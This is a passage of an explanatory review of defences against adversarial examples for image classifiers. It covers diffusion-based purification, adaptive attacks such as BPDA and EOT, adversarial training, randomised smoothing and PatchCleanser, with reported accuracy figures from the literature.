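
### Adding noise and removing it

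A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, random noise is added to a clean image, and the network ε_θ learns to predict that noise by minimising the squared error. DiffPure uses a diffusion model already trained to generate images as a purifier, without further training.

The noising step mixes the attacked picture x_a with random noise ε, drawn from a normal distribution:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\;x_a + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\epsilon.$$

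The number ᾱ_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level t rises, so the picture fades while the noise grows. The model then works backwards from level t to level 0. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, write each denoising step as

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z_t.$$

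Here α_t is the value for step t, and ᾱ_t is the product of the α values up to that step. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the current picture. The formula then subtracts a small share of that estimate, rescales the picture, and adds a little fresh noise z_t of strength σ_t. After the last step, the classifier receives the final picture.

For the small CIFAR-10 photographs, DiffPure adds noise for 100 steps of a 1,000-step process. With the usual noise schedule, ᾱ is then about 0.9, and the noise typically changes each pixel value by around 40 levels out of 255. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change each value by at most eight. The perturbation remains in the noisy picture at about 95% of its strength. But the model trained on clean pictures with noise added, so when it removes the noise it tends to remove the much fainter perturbation too.

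Nie and colleagues found that clean accuracy fell steadily as they added more noise, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell. On a scale where 1 is the full process, the best noise level was 0.075 against a limit of 8/255 per pixel value, 0.1 against a limit on the total change, and 0.15 against an attack that shifts pixels sideways. For the face photographs they used 0.4 or 0.5. Because the best level varies with the attack, a defender who must fix one level in advance has to guess what kind of attack will come.

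They also derived a limit on how far the purified picture x̂ can end up from the clean original x. With high probability,

$$\lVert \hat{x} - x\rVert \;\le\; \lVert \delta\rVert + C_1\sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1} + C_2\,\gamma,$$

where δ is the perturbation, C₁ and C₂ are constants, and γ grows with the noise level. The right-hand side is smallest when there is no noise, and it then equals the size of the perturbation. So the bound describes the damage that noise can do to the picture, and the benefit needs a separate argument.

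### What DiffPure's argument proves

Nie and colleagues base that argument on what noise does to whole collections of pictures. Let p_t be the distribution of clean pictures after noising to level t, and q_t the distribution of attacked pictures after the same noising. They prove that

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\Vert\,q_t) \le 0,$$

where D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. More noise never makes the two collections easier to tell apart. At full noise both are essentially static. At some intermediate level they should be so similar that a model trained to denoise clean pictures works equally well on attacked ones.

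As *NADD* points out, the theorem does not establish that any particular picture keeps its class. Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of cats and dogs, and a purifier turns every attacked cat into a convincing dog and every attacked dog into a convincing cat. The purified collection would match the clean one perfectly, but the classifier would get every picture wrong. *NADD* gives a milder example, using numbers clustered around 1 and −1. Noise can move a number that started near 1 so far that the model places it in the cluster around −1.

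The theorem also does not guarantee that the collections become similar enough before the noise destroys the object. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) argue in *ADBM* that at the noise levels DiffPure can use, noised attacked pictures often still differ noticeably from noised clean ones.

Measurements also contradict the idea that purification simply restores the clean image. Liu and Wei found that DiffPure's procedure increased the average distance between attacked CIFAR-10 images and their clean originals from 1.08 to 3.64, and lowered a standard measure of visual similarity from 0.97 to 0.80. The distribution of purified images did move closer to that of clean images, consistent with the theorem, but across different purifiers and noise levels this closeness did not reliably predict robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues likewise found that purifiers mostly smooth or redirect a perturbation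 and seldom reverse it.

Purification can still be useful despite these findings, because a classifier can recognise a dog whose fur differs from the original, but DiffPure's protection has to be demonstrated by attacking it. In Nie and colleagues' own tests on CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept 70.6% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained classifier of the same design without extra training data. Stronger attacks by Li and colleagues and others have since reduced DiffPure's score to about 46%.

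Supporters emphasise performance against attacks that the defender did not expect. In another of Nie and colleagues' tests, a classifier adversarially trained on per-pixel changes kept 49.0% accuracy against such changes but only 4.8% against the attack that shifts pixels sideways. DiffPure, which had trained on neither attack, scored 70.0% and 55.0% respectively. These figures come from the same early attack methods, so the true values are probably lower. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that DiffPure is too slow for real-time use and cannot defend against changes in colour.

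### Newer purifiers

Recent designs change the training, the number of steps, the amount of noise, or the procedure itself. Li and colleagues changed the training. Their bridge model starts from noised attacked pictures and learns to arrive at the clean originals, so it does not depend on the two noised collections being alike. With x as the clean picture, δ as the perturbation and T as the noise level at which purification begins, the training picture at level t is

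$$x_t = c_t\,\delta + \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\;x + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\epsilon,$$

where c_t sets how much of the perturbation is present:

$$c_t = \frac{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}{1-\bar{\alpha}_T}\cdot\frac{\bar{\alpha}_T}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}.$$

At t = T, the term c_t δ contains as much of the perturbation as ordinary noising would leave. The term shrinks to zero as t approaches 0, so the model learns to remove the perturbation gradually along with the noise. Engineers can fine-tune an existing diffusion model this way instead of training a new one. Under Li and colleagues' own adaptive attack on CIFAR-10, the bridge model beat DiffPure by an average of 4.4 points. However, like adversarial training, it requires attacks to train on.

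Few-step purifiers are meant to reduce computing time. Many use a consistency model, which *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds* (2024) describes as a network trained to give the same output from every point along a denoising path. It can therefore turn a noisy picture into a clean one in a single step. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) applies such a model to a compact code that an encoder produces from the picture, then decodes the result. Its training also includes adversarial perturbations.

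Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, combine a consistency model with the bridge formula. They guide the purifier with a map of the picture's outlines to preserve details that a few quick steps might lose. They report about 0.2 seconds per picture, against 53 seconds for DiffPure. On ImageNet at 4/255, they report 78.2% clean accuracy and 75.6% robust accuracy under 100 steps of PGD.

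Those scores warrant caution because the main text does not specify whether PGD ran through the purifier or only through the classifier. Doubling the budget to 8/255 and the number of steps to 200 lowered robust accuracy by only 1.4 points, as one might expect if the attack had left out the purifier. When Huang and colleagues used Diff-PGD, an attack that itself uses a diffusion model, accuracy at 8/255 was 63.0% on the same type of classifier and 38.2% on a vision transformer.

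*NADD* takes the opposite approach to most purifiers and adds far more noise, which requires another way to preserve the content. An earlier purifier called GDMP, as *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) explains, pulls the picture back towards the input during denoising. But if the input contains a perturbation, this can restore the perturbation as well. *NADD* instead pulls the picture towards a random point at a moderate distance from the input, near enough to keep the object but not so near as to rebuild the attack. If v is a random direction, the target is

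$$\bar{x} = x_a + r\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}, \qquad \kappa_{\min} \le r \le \kappa_{\max}.$$

The pull weakens as the noise falls, and it stops before the end, so the diffusion model fills in the fine detail alone. *NADD* also adds fresh noise at intervals during denoising. A faster type of diffusion model cuts the time to 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 4.13 seconds for DiffPure on the same hardware.

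*NADD* reports 44.2% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Huang and colleagues reported 74.8% for their purifier, also under AutoAttack at 4/255. The gap may have more to do with how each team applied the attack than with the purifiers. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which proposes another purifier, cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of diffusion purifiers and PGD with EOT was a better test.

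Some purifiers of 2026 replace the denoising run with a search. *PurSAMERE* (2026) adjusts the image to reduce a model's error in reconstructing it from noisy copies, and favours images for which this error stays low under small changes. In its designers' tests on CIFAR-10 with 20 steps of BPDA, raising one setting from 2 to 3 increased robust accuracy from 48.2% to 69.1% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.2% to 85.7%.

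Such purifiers are hard to test. *TARO* (2026), which also purifies by optimisation, explains that each update depends on a gradient, so an attacker must work out how that gradient changes to find the true effect of changing a pixel. If an attack treats the gradient as fixed, it targets only an incomplete version of the defence. BPDA also uses an approximation in the backward pass, so an attack with complete gradients might lower *PurSAMERE*'s score.

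Researchers have applied the same ideas to audio. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) describes AudioPure, which applies DiffPure's two steps to recordings. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) adds a gate that varies the purification from one recording to another. Under an adaptive attack with BPDA and EOT, the gated purifier did better than DiffPure on both fake-speech detectors tested, although a fixed transformation did better still on one of them.

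## The case that no transformation is enough

Sceptics argue that putting a transformation g in front of a model f just produces another model, f(g(x)), which an attacker who knows g can attack like any other. Attackers also have the advantage of looking for a weakness after defenders have committed to a design. As *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* points out, one successful attack shows that a defence fails, whereas its designers would have to show that no attack can succeed.

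The "robust sparse Fourier transform" is one transformation that proved insufficient. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined it and twelve other defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The defence keeps only the strongest wave patterns in a picture, rebuilds the picture from them and gives it to a classifier trained on such pictures. It is meant to stop attackers who change a few pixels by any amount. Its designers attacked the classifier alone and reported over 75% accuracy on MNIST digits with 55 changed pixels, although changing 25 pixels can be enough to alter which digit a person sees. Every step of the transformation has a usable gradient, so Tramèr and colleagues ran a standard attack through the transformation and classifier together. This attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended model.

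The argument does not prove that every transformation must fail, since f(g(x)) could be a more robust model than f. Tramèr and colleagues accept that some versions of the techniques they defeated may help, but they think any claim that a defence works should be tested with a strong adaptive attack. Such attacks have eliminated most of the claimed protection.

### Getting a gradient through the transformation

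By the chain rule, the gradient of the defended system is the classifier's gradient multiplied by the derivative of g. For JPEG or colour rounding, that derivative is zero almost everywhere, so BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) substitutes the derivative of a smooth stand-in. The simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. It suits transformations whose output is close to their input, and gives

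$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

With BPDA, the attacker transforms the current picture, computes the classifier's gradient at the transformed picture, and uses it to adjust the untransformed one. For example, when pixel values are rounded to eight levels, the lowest threshold is about 18, so a value of 15 rounds to 0. If the classifier's gradient points towards a brighter pixel, the attacker raises the value to 17, which still rounds to 0, and then to 19, which rounds to 36. The true gradient is zero throughout, but the attacker crosses the threshold by changing the pixel by only 4, half of the 8 allowed.

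The real transformation must still run on the forward pass, because the attacker needs to know what the classifier receives. *Obfuscated Gradients* found that using the stand-in on both the forward and backward passes made the attack much weaker or useless. BPDA also tends to need more steps than an ordinary attack, because each step uses an approximate gradient.

Some transformations need a different stand-in. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The stand-in drops the rounding and records how far the value lies above each threshold. An attack using this stand-in cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the 50% that the designers measured to 0%, at a budget of about 8/255.

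### Why the identity fails for diffusion purifiers

Wang and colleagues compared two stand-ins on ImageNet-type pictures with a perturbation budget of 4/255. They built two adaptive attacks against a light diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, then tested the resulting pictures on other defences. One attack used the identity on the backward pass. The other used the light purifier's own gradient, so that purifier served as a trained stand-in for the heavier ones. The table gives the percentage of pictures misclassified.

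| Attack | Mean filter | Noise and blur | JPEG, quality 20 | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the classifier alone | 31.4 | 32.8 | 19.4 | 6.0 |
| Identity as stand-in | 77.6 | 81.8 | 54.2 | 15.8 |
| Trained purifier as stand-in | 94.2 | 96.2 | 82.2 | 63.6 |

Wang and colleagues explain the difference by how much each defence alters a clean picture. Filters and JPEG leave its structure largely intact. If an attacker brightens a patch, the patch is usually brighter afterwards, so treating the defence as the identity gives roughly the right direction. A diffusion purifier redraws texture even in clean pictures, and a change to one pixel may reappear elsewhere or not at all.

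The figures for JPEG understate how effective the identity method is, because the attack did not run JPEG. When the attack did run it, as *Obfuscated Gradients* describes, the method defeated JPEG completely. Against DiffPure, a better gradient quadruples the attack's 15.8% success rate, so the original figure overstates how much protection DiffPure gives.

### Averaging over random draws

Against random transformations, attackers use EOT (expectation over transformation). If θ stands for the random settings and L for the attacker's loss, the attacker draws m settings and computes

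$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[L(f(g_\theta(x)), y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_x L\left(f(g_{\theta_j}(x)), y\right).$$

An attack on a defence that averages predictions over random transformations should average gradients over those transformations at every step. Mixup Inference blends each picture with 15 randomly chosen others and averages the predictions. Its designers attacked it by averaging several finished perturbations and reported about 57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients at each step instead and reduced robust accuracy to 43.9%. The underlying classifier was already adversarially trained and scored 42.5% without the blending, so the transformation added only 1.4 percentage points.

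An attacker can easily combine EOT with BPDA. Against a defence such as image quilting, which is random and has no usable gradient, the attacker averages many approximate gradients.

### Exact gradients through long purifiers

A diffusion purifier has a gradient, but computing it normally means keeping the network's internal values from every denoising step in memory. With a hundred or more steps, these values can exceed a graphics processor's memory. Nie and colleagues used an approximation when they tested DiffPure, and many later evaluations used shorter purifiers or other shortcuts.

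Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, instead use gradient checkpointing, which repeats some computation to save memory:

1. Run the purifier forwards and save only the picture and the random noise at each step.
2. Go to the last step, reload its picture, and repeat that one step with the same noise.
3. Compute the gradient of this step and multiply it by the gradient already found for the later steps.
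4. Discard the internal values and do the same for the preceding step, until reaching the original input.

If D is one denoising step, z_t its saved noise and L the attacker's loss, each pass through the loop computes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t-1}}\cdot\frac{\partial D(x_t, z_t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

This gives the exact gradient for that run of the purifier. The memory needed for internal values no longer grows with the number of steps, though the attacker must compute each step twice. Du and colleagues combine this with EOT, since the exact gradient for one run may still be a poor guide to the next. Such attacks are one reason DiffPure's measured robust accuracy has fallen so far since 2022.

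### Signs of gradient masking

An evaluator can often tell that an attack failed for lack of a gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients* lists five signs:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attack that has no access to the defended model's gradients does better than one that has. In one test of thermometer encoding, pictures prepared against a different model cut accuracy to 67%, while the designers' direct attack left it at 80%.
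- An attack with no limit on the perturbation succeeds less than 100% of the time.
- Random changes within the budget fool the model where a gradient attack does not.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Tramèr and colleagues found an implausible result in a defence built from many classifiers. Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy against an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Such an attacker can turn every picture the same uniform grey, so no model should do better than guessing. The designers had argued that accuracy fell rapidly towards zero as the allowed change grew, and cited this as evidence for their approach.

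An adaptive attack that does hardly better than an unaware one is also suspicious, as in Belousov and colleagues' test of dithering.

These checks can miss a problem. *Auto-ART* (2026), which automates robustness tests, reports detecting gradient masking in 11 of 12 setups known to have it, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be as low as 64%. Tramèr and colleagues doubt that automation can replace an attack designed for each defence, because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences they studied.

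### What happened to the early defences

In *Obfuscated Gradients*, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference whose designers claimed they worked against an attacker with full knowledge. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the paper's new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive evaluation, up from about a third in 2018. Tramèr and colleagues still lowered the robustness of all thirteen defences they chose. They needed no new techniques, because the designers had mostly tested their defences with attacks suited to earlier ones.

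The table shows robust accuracy before and after the new attacks for several input transformations. The datasets and budgets differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Defence | Kind | Designers' attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues' strongest transformation | Fixed | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Fixed, random | 32.8% | 0% |
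| PixelDefend | Learned | 46% | 9% |
| ME-Net | Fixed, random | 35% | 15% |

Athalye and his co-authors broke all five of Guo and colleagues' transformations. They used EOT against cropping, BPDA against bit-depth reduction and JPEG, and both against total variation minimisation and quilting. The attacks reduced accuracy to 0% at the smallest perturbation size Guo and colleagues had considered. The designers of random resizing had dismissed an attack over many random settings as "computationally impossible". Athalye and his co-authors carried it out with EOT, and accuracy fell to 0% even when an attack counted as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

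The learned defences did little better. PixelDefend uses a generative model to search for the most probable image within a small distance of the input. BPDA can attack it without the gradient of this search, which PixelDefend's designers thought was too long to differentiate.

Defense-GAN kept 55% accuracy on MNIST digits under attack because its search of the generator's outputs is imperfect. Researchers found images that the generator could produce exactly, that looked like the original digit, and that the classifier got wrong. A perfect search would return these images unchanged, and accuracy would be 0%. The actual search sometimes returns a different image, which makes the attack fail. Many purifiers depend on the assumption that an adversarial perturbation must move an image off the manifold of natural images, and these results show that it was wrong even for handwritten digits.

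ME-Net drops random pixels and rebuilds the picture from the rest. Its designers evaluated it fairly carefully, using BPDA, but did not average gradients over the random choice of pixels. Averaging 40 gradients per step lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 35% to 15%. Much of the remaining accuracy came from the classifier, which had trained on rebuilt pictures and kept about 10% accuracy when attacked without the transformation.

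Combining ME-Net with adversarial training worked less well than adversarial training alone. The combination scored 50% in the original test but 32% in the new one, while adversarial training alone gave the same architecture more than 40%. Adversarial training depends on the attacks used, and the model probably learned too little from attacks that the transformation had weakened.

### Why random transformations lose their protection

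*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) gives reasons to expect that random defences defeated by EOT would still fail with more randomness.

They began by repeating earlier attacks without EOT. Against Guo and colleagues' transformations, the original attack used 30,000 gradient computations per picture and always succeeded. Ordinary PGD with 1,000 small steps succeeded 99% of the time. Against random resizing, 200 steps succeeded every time. Many small steps average out modest randomness, so these defences had never been random enough to require EOT. EOT did help against strong random noise. With 1,000 gradient computations each, PGD with EOT made the model give a chosen wrong answer for 40.3% of pictures, compared with 34.8% for PGD alone.

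Strong randomness also makes the classifier less accurate, so engineers usually train it on transformed pictures until it gives the same answer whatever the random draw. Gao and colleagues call this property invariance. A perfectly invariant classifier F satisfies F(t(x)) = F(x) for every picture x and every random transformation t. The transformation then never changes an answer, including a wrong answer that an attacker has caused.

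They prove the trade-off in a case where the input is a single number. The two classes follow normal distributions with means 1 and −1, both with standard deviation 1. The best classifier checks whether the number is positive. The attacker can move the number by up to ε, and the defence adds a random shift with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. The table gives the results of their formulas for ε = 0.5 and σ = 1.

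| Classifier | Correct without attack | Share of those that survive attack | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random shift, retrained classifier | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Retrained, with majority vote over many shifts | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the middle column, which rises when the defence is added and falls back as retraining and voting restore clean accuracy. With many votes, the system behaves exactly like the undefended classifier. The last column shows that, in this example, the random shift never increases the number of correct answers under attack. The shift makes the classifier wrong more often even without an attack, and the inputs it still classifies correctly are the ones that are harder to attack.

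The same pattern appeared on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. One defence, BaRT, applies a random series of transformations; Gao and colleagues used up to six. Training the classifier on BaRT's outputs raised clean accuracy above 90%, but the attack then succeeded almost every time. When the defence was strong random noise, forcing the classifier to give a chosen wrong answer was nearly impossible before retraining and much easier afterwards.

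This bears on Guo and colleagues' best results, which came from classifiers retrained on transformed pictures. Retraining helped against attackers who did not know about the transformation, but Gao and colleagues' findings suggest that it would help attackers who did know. Gao and colleagues did not test DiffPure, and they exempt randomised methods that come with a certificate.

### The sceptics' alternative

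Adversarial training gives up on removing the perturbation and teaches the model to answer correctly in its presence. With w for the model's parameters, it solves

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\left(f_{w}(x+\delta),\, y\right)\right].$$

PGD approximates the inner maximum for each batch of training images. The gradient stays usable throughout, so standard attacks are a fair test. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked Mądry and colleagues' model and could not reduce its robustness below what its designers had claimed. The model kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of about 8/255.

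*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is the standard ranking of such models. In spring 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model scored 93.68% on clean pictures and 73.71% under attack at 8/255. The leading ImageNet model scored 78.62% on clean pictures and 59.68% under attack at 4/255. Ordinarily trained models score 0% under attack in both tests. Progress has required a lot of data. According to RobustBench, several leading CIFAR-10 models trained on an extra 50 million synthetic images.

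The ranking does not directly compare adversarial training with purifiers, because its rules exclude JPEG, DiffPure and most similar defences. Croce and colleagues leave out defences that use randomness, contain an optimisation loop or generally have zero gradients, since these features often only make attacks harder to run.

Even within the ranking, a step added to a robust model can appear to improve robustness when it does not. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in the internal values of an adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it appeared to raise robust accuracy from 42.67% to 44.78%. RobustBench reports that an attack using BPDA then reduced this to 42.25%, slightly below the accuracy without MeanSparse. For a MeanSparse model on CIFAR-10, Bunzel gives 75.28%, but RobustBench now lists 73.10%.

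Adversarial training is not a complete defence either. The best CIFAR-10 model still misclassifies more than a quarter of attacked pictures, and Bunzel reports that adversarial training lowers accuracy on unattacked pictures by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ImageNet.

### Replies to the sceptics

Supporters of transformations reply that many defenders cannot retrain their model, for instance because they rent it. Du and colleagues, who developed stronger attacks on purifiers, still see the ability to work without retraining as the main appeal of these defences. An imperfect transformation may be the only protection available to defenders who cannot retrain.

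Supporters of transformations also question whether the adaptive attacker is realistic. In Wang and colleagues' tests, PGD attacks computed against the classifier alone fooled it every time when it was undefended, but only 6% of the time behind DiffPure. Gao and colleagues agree that random transformations make attacks harder for someone who knows little about them and can try only a few pictures. Tramèr and colleagues answer that "defending against a naïve attacker is not hard" and that such tests serve only as a sanity check. That standard is reasonable for judging a claim of security, but a defence that fails it may still be useful to a website whose attackers mostly reuse public code. The case for such a defence is weaker if attackers can work out which transformation a system uses, or if an attack prepared against one purifier also works on another.

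Finally, adversarial training protects less well against changes it did not train on, a limit that *Obfuscated Gradients* noted in 2018. *Auto-ART* tested ten leading CIFAR-10 models under several kinds of budget and found an average gap of 23.5 points between their usual robust accuracy and their worst case. Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on changes that no attacker planned. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinarily trained model correctly labelled 74.4% of pictures with heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained models correctly labelled between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unfavourable example, since adversarial training helps on average across the common kinds of image damage they test. Purifiers have a similar problem, because the best noise level for DiffPure depends on the attack.

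## The case for combining a fixed step with a learned one

Supporters of combined designs want a certificate instead of a measured robust accuracy, which a better attack could lower. But proofs that work from a network's own parameters scale poorly to large models, so supporters base the proof on a fixed step that is simple enough to analyse, such as adding random noise or covering part of the image. The learned part then only has to recover the accuracy lost in the fixed step.

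### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds so much noise that a small adversarial change makes little difference. Earlier researchers had proposed the method with weaker guarantees. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the strongest guarantee possible without further knowledge of the classifier.

1. Make many copies of x and add fresh Gaussian noise to every value in each copy. The noise has mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
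2. Classify each copy and take the class with the most votes.
3. From the vote count, compute p, a lower bound on the share of votes this class would win over infinitely many copies.
4. If p is above one half, certify that the majority class stays the same for every change shorter than R. Otherwise, abstain.

The certified radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It gives the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to guess the winning class and 100,000 more to compute p, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius.

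Suppose σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, R is about 0.64. A 32 by 32 colour picture has 3,072 values, so a change of 8/255 to every value has length 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. This is larger than R, so the certificate does not cover it. For R to reach 1.74 with the same noise, the winning class would need about 99.97% of the votes.

### Why nobody has to trust the denoiser

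The noisy copies of the original picture form a cloud around it, and those of the attacked picture form an identical cloud a short distance away. If that distance is small compared with σ, the two clouds overlap heavily, so a classifier that usually gives one answer in the first cloud must also give it often in the second.

Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would suit the attacker best. It has a flat boundary at right angles to the change δ, with all its wrong answers on the side towards which the attacker moves the picture. Even with this classifier, the original class keeps a share of the votes equal to

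$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right).$$

The share stays above one half if δ is shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p), the certified radius. In the example, a change of length 0.5 could reduce a 90% share to 61% but no further.

The proof uses only one fact about whatever follows the noise, namely how often it returns the winning class on noisy copies of x. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* states the theorem for "any deterministic or random function". *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this the black-box property of smoothing. An engineer can therefore insert a trained denoiser D and let the system vote on

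$$f(D(x+\varepsilon)), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

A poor denoiser lowers p and shrinks the radius, but it cannot make the certificate false. The certificate holds even if an attacker knows every parameter of D and follows its exact gradient, which answers the sceptics' point that f(g(x)) is just another model to attack. DiffPure has no such certificate because it does not count votes over many noisy copies.

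### From custom denoisers to diffusion models

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test pictures that a system classifies correctly with a certificate of at least that radius. It is a lower limit on accuracy under attack.

The fixed step, adding Gaussian noise, gives a valid but nearly useless certificate on its own, because ordinary classifiers cannot recognise very noisy pictures. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) tested this with a standard ImageNet classifier, whose certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 4% without a denoiser and 33% with one. The denoiser only has to remove the noise that the defender added and does not have to find the adversarial perturbation.

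"Denoised Smoothing: A Provable Defense for Pretrained Classifiers" tests denoisers trained to reproduce the clean picture, to preserve the classifier's answer, or to do both in turn. On CIFAR-10, training only to preserve the answer worked best. For a classifier that the defender can query but not inspect, the paper trains the denoiser on substitute classifiers, and certified accuracy on ImageNet was still 31%. A classifier that Cohen and colleagues had trained on noisy pictures reached 49%, but their approach requires retraining the classifier. The paper also applies its method to commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai.

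Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model. They chose the diffusion level whose noise matches σ,

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}{\bar{\alpha}_t},$$

and ran the network once, taking its direct estimate of the clean picture. With an unmodified classifier, certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 rose to 71.1%. On CIFAR-10 it was 63.0%, or 65.5% after some further training of the classifier on denoised pictures.

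Part of the gain came from a better classifier. When Carlini and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data, certified accuracy fell from 63.0% to 55.7%, still above the 41% that Salman and colleagues achieved.

A single denoising pass produces a blurry but mostly faithful image. The usual long diffusion run produces a sharper one, but it sometimes adds details that belong to another class, and classifiers did worse on the results. The fresh noise added at each step may be the cause, because a multi-step method without it beat the single pass. At σ = 1 on CIFAR-10, that method raised one classifier's accuracy from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it needed 35 network runs per copy.

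### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has tried to correct the denoiser's mistakes and to choose the noise level more flexibly. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) searched for noise that the diffusion model removes badly and trained the classifier on the resulting pictures. Its certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 was 74%, compared with 68% for one trained on ordinary denoised pictures. They tested only 100 pictures, so the difference is six pictures.

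In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) let a network choose the noise level σ for each picture. An attacker might change that choice, which could invalidate the usual proof of robustness. They proved that the certificate still holds if σ is constant throughout the certified region, and formalised their proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. A separate round of smoothing certifies the choice of σ, and the final radius is the smaller of the radii certified for σ and for the classification.

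The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent.

| System | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, classifier trained on noise | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 |
| Salman and colleagues, custom denoiser | 33 | 14 | 6 | – |
| Carlini and colleagues, diffusion model | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, retrained classifier | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 |
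| Sun and colleagues, σ chosen per picture | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The first four rows use the best noise level for each radius, so no single system achieves a whole row. The last row describes one system, which chooses σ for each picture. In the same study, a diffusion denoiser with σ fixed at 0.5 scored about four points higher at radii 0.5 and 1.0 but certified nothing at 2.0. Choosing σ for each picture therefore extends the range of the certificate but somewhat reduces accuracy at small radii.

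### PatchCleanser

Smoothing is little use against an adversarial patch, a small area where the attacker can set every pixel to any value. A square covering 2% of a 224 by 224 colour photograph contains about 3,000 values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing each of these by the full range produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 55. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) uses masks instead of noise. It blanks out parts of the picture according to a fixed rule and leaves recognition to any trained classifier.

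The defender first chooses a set of masks such that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it lies. If neighbouring masks start s pixels apart and the patch is p pixels wide, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. For a patch 32 pixels wide, a six-by-six grid of masks needs s = 33, so each mask is 64 pixels wide and hides about 8% of the photograph. The system then works in two rounds:

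1. Apply each of the 36 masks in turn and classify the results. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. If they disagree, take each mask that gave a minority answer, leave it in place, and add each of the 36 masks as a second one. If the answer never changes, return it.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, return the majority answer from the first round.

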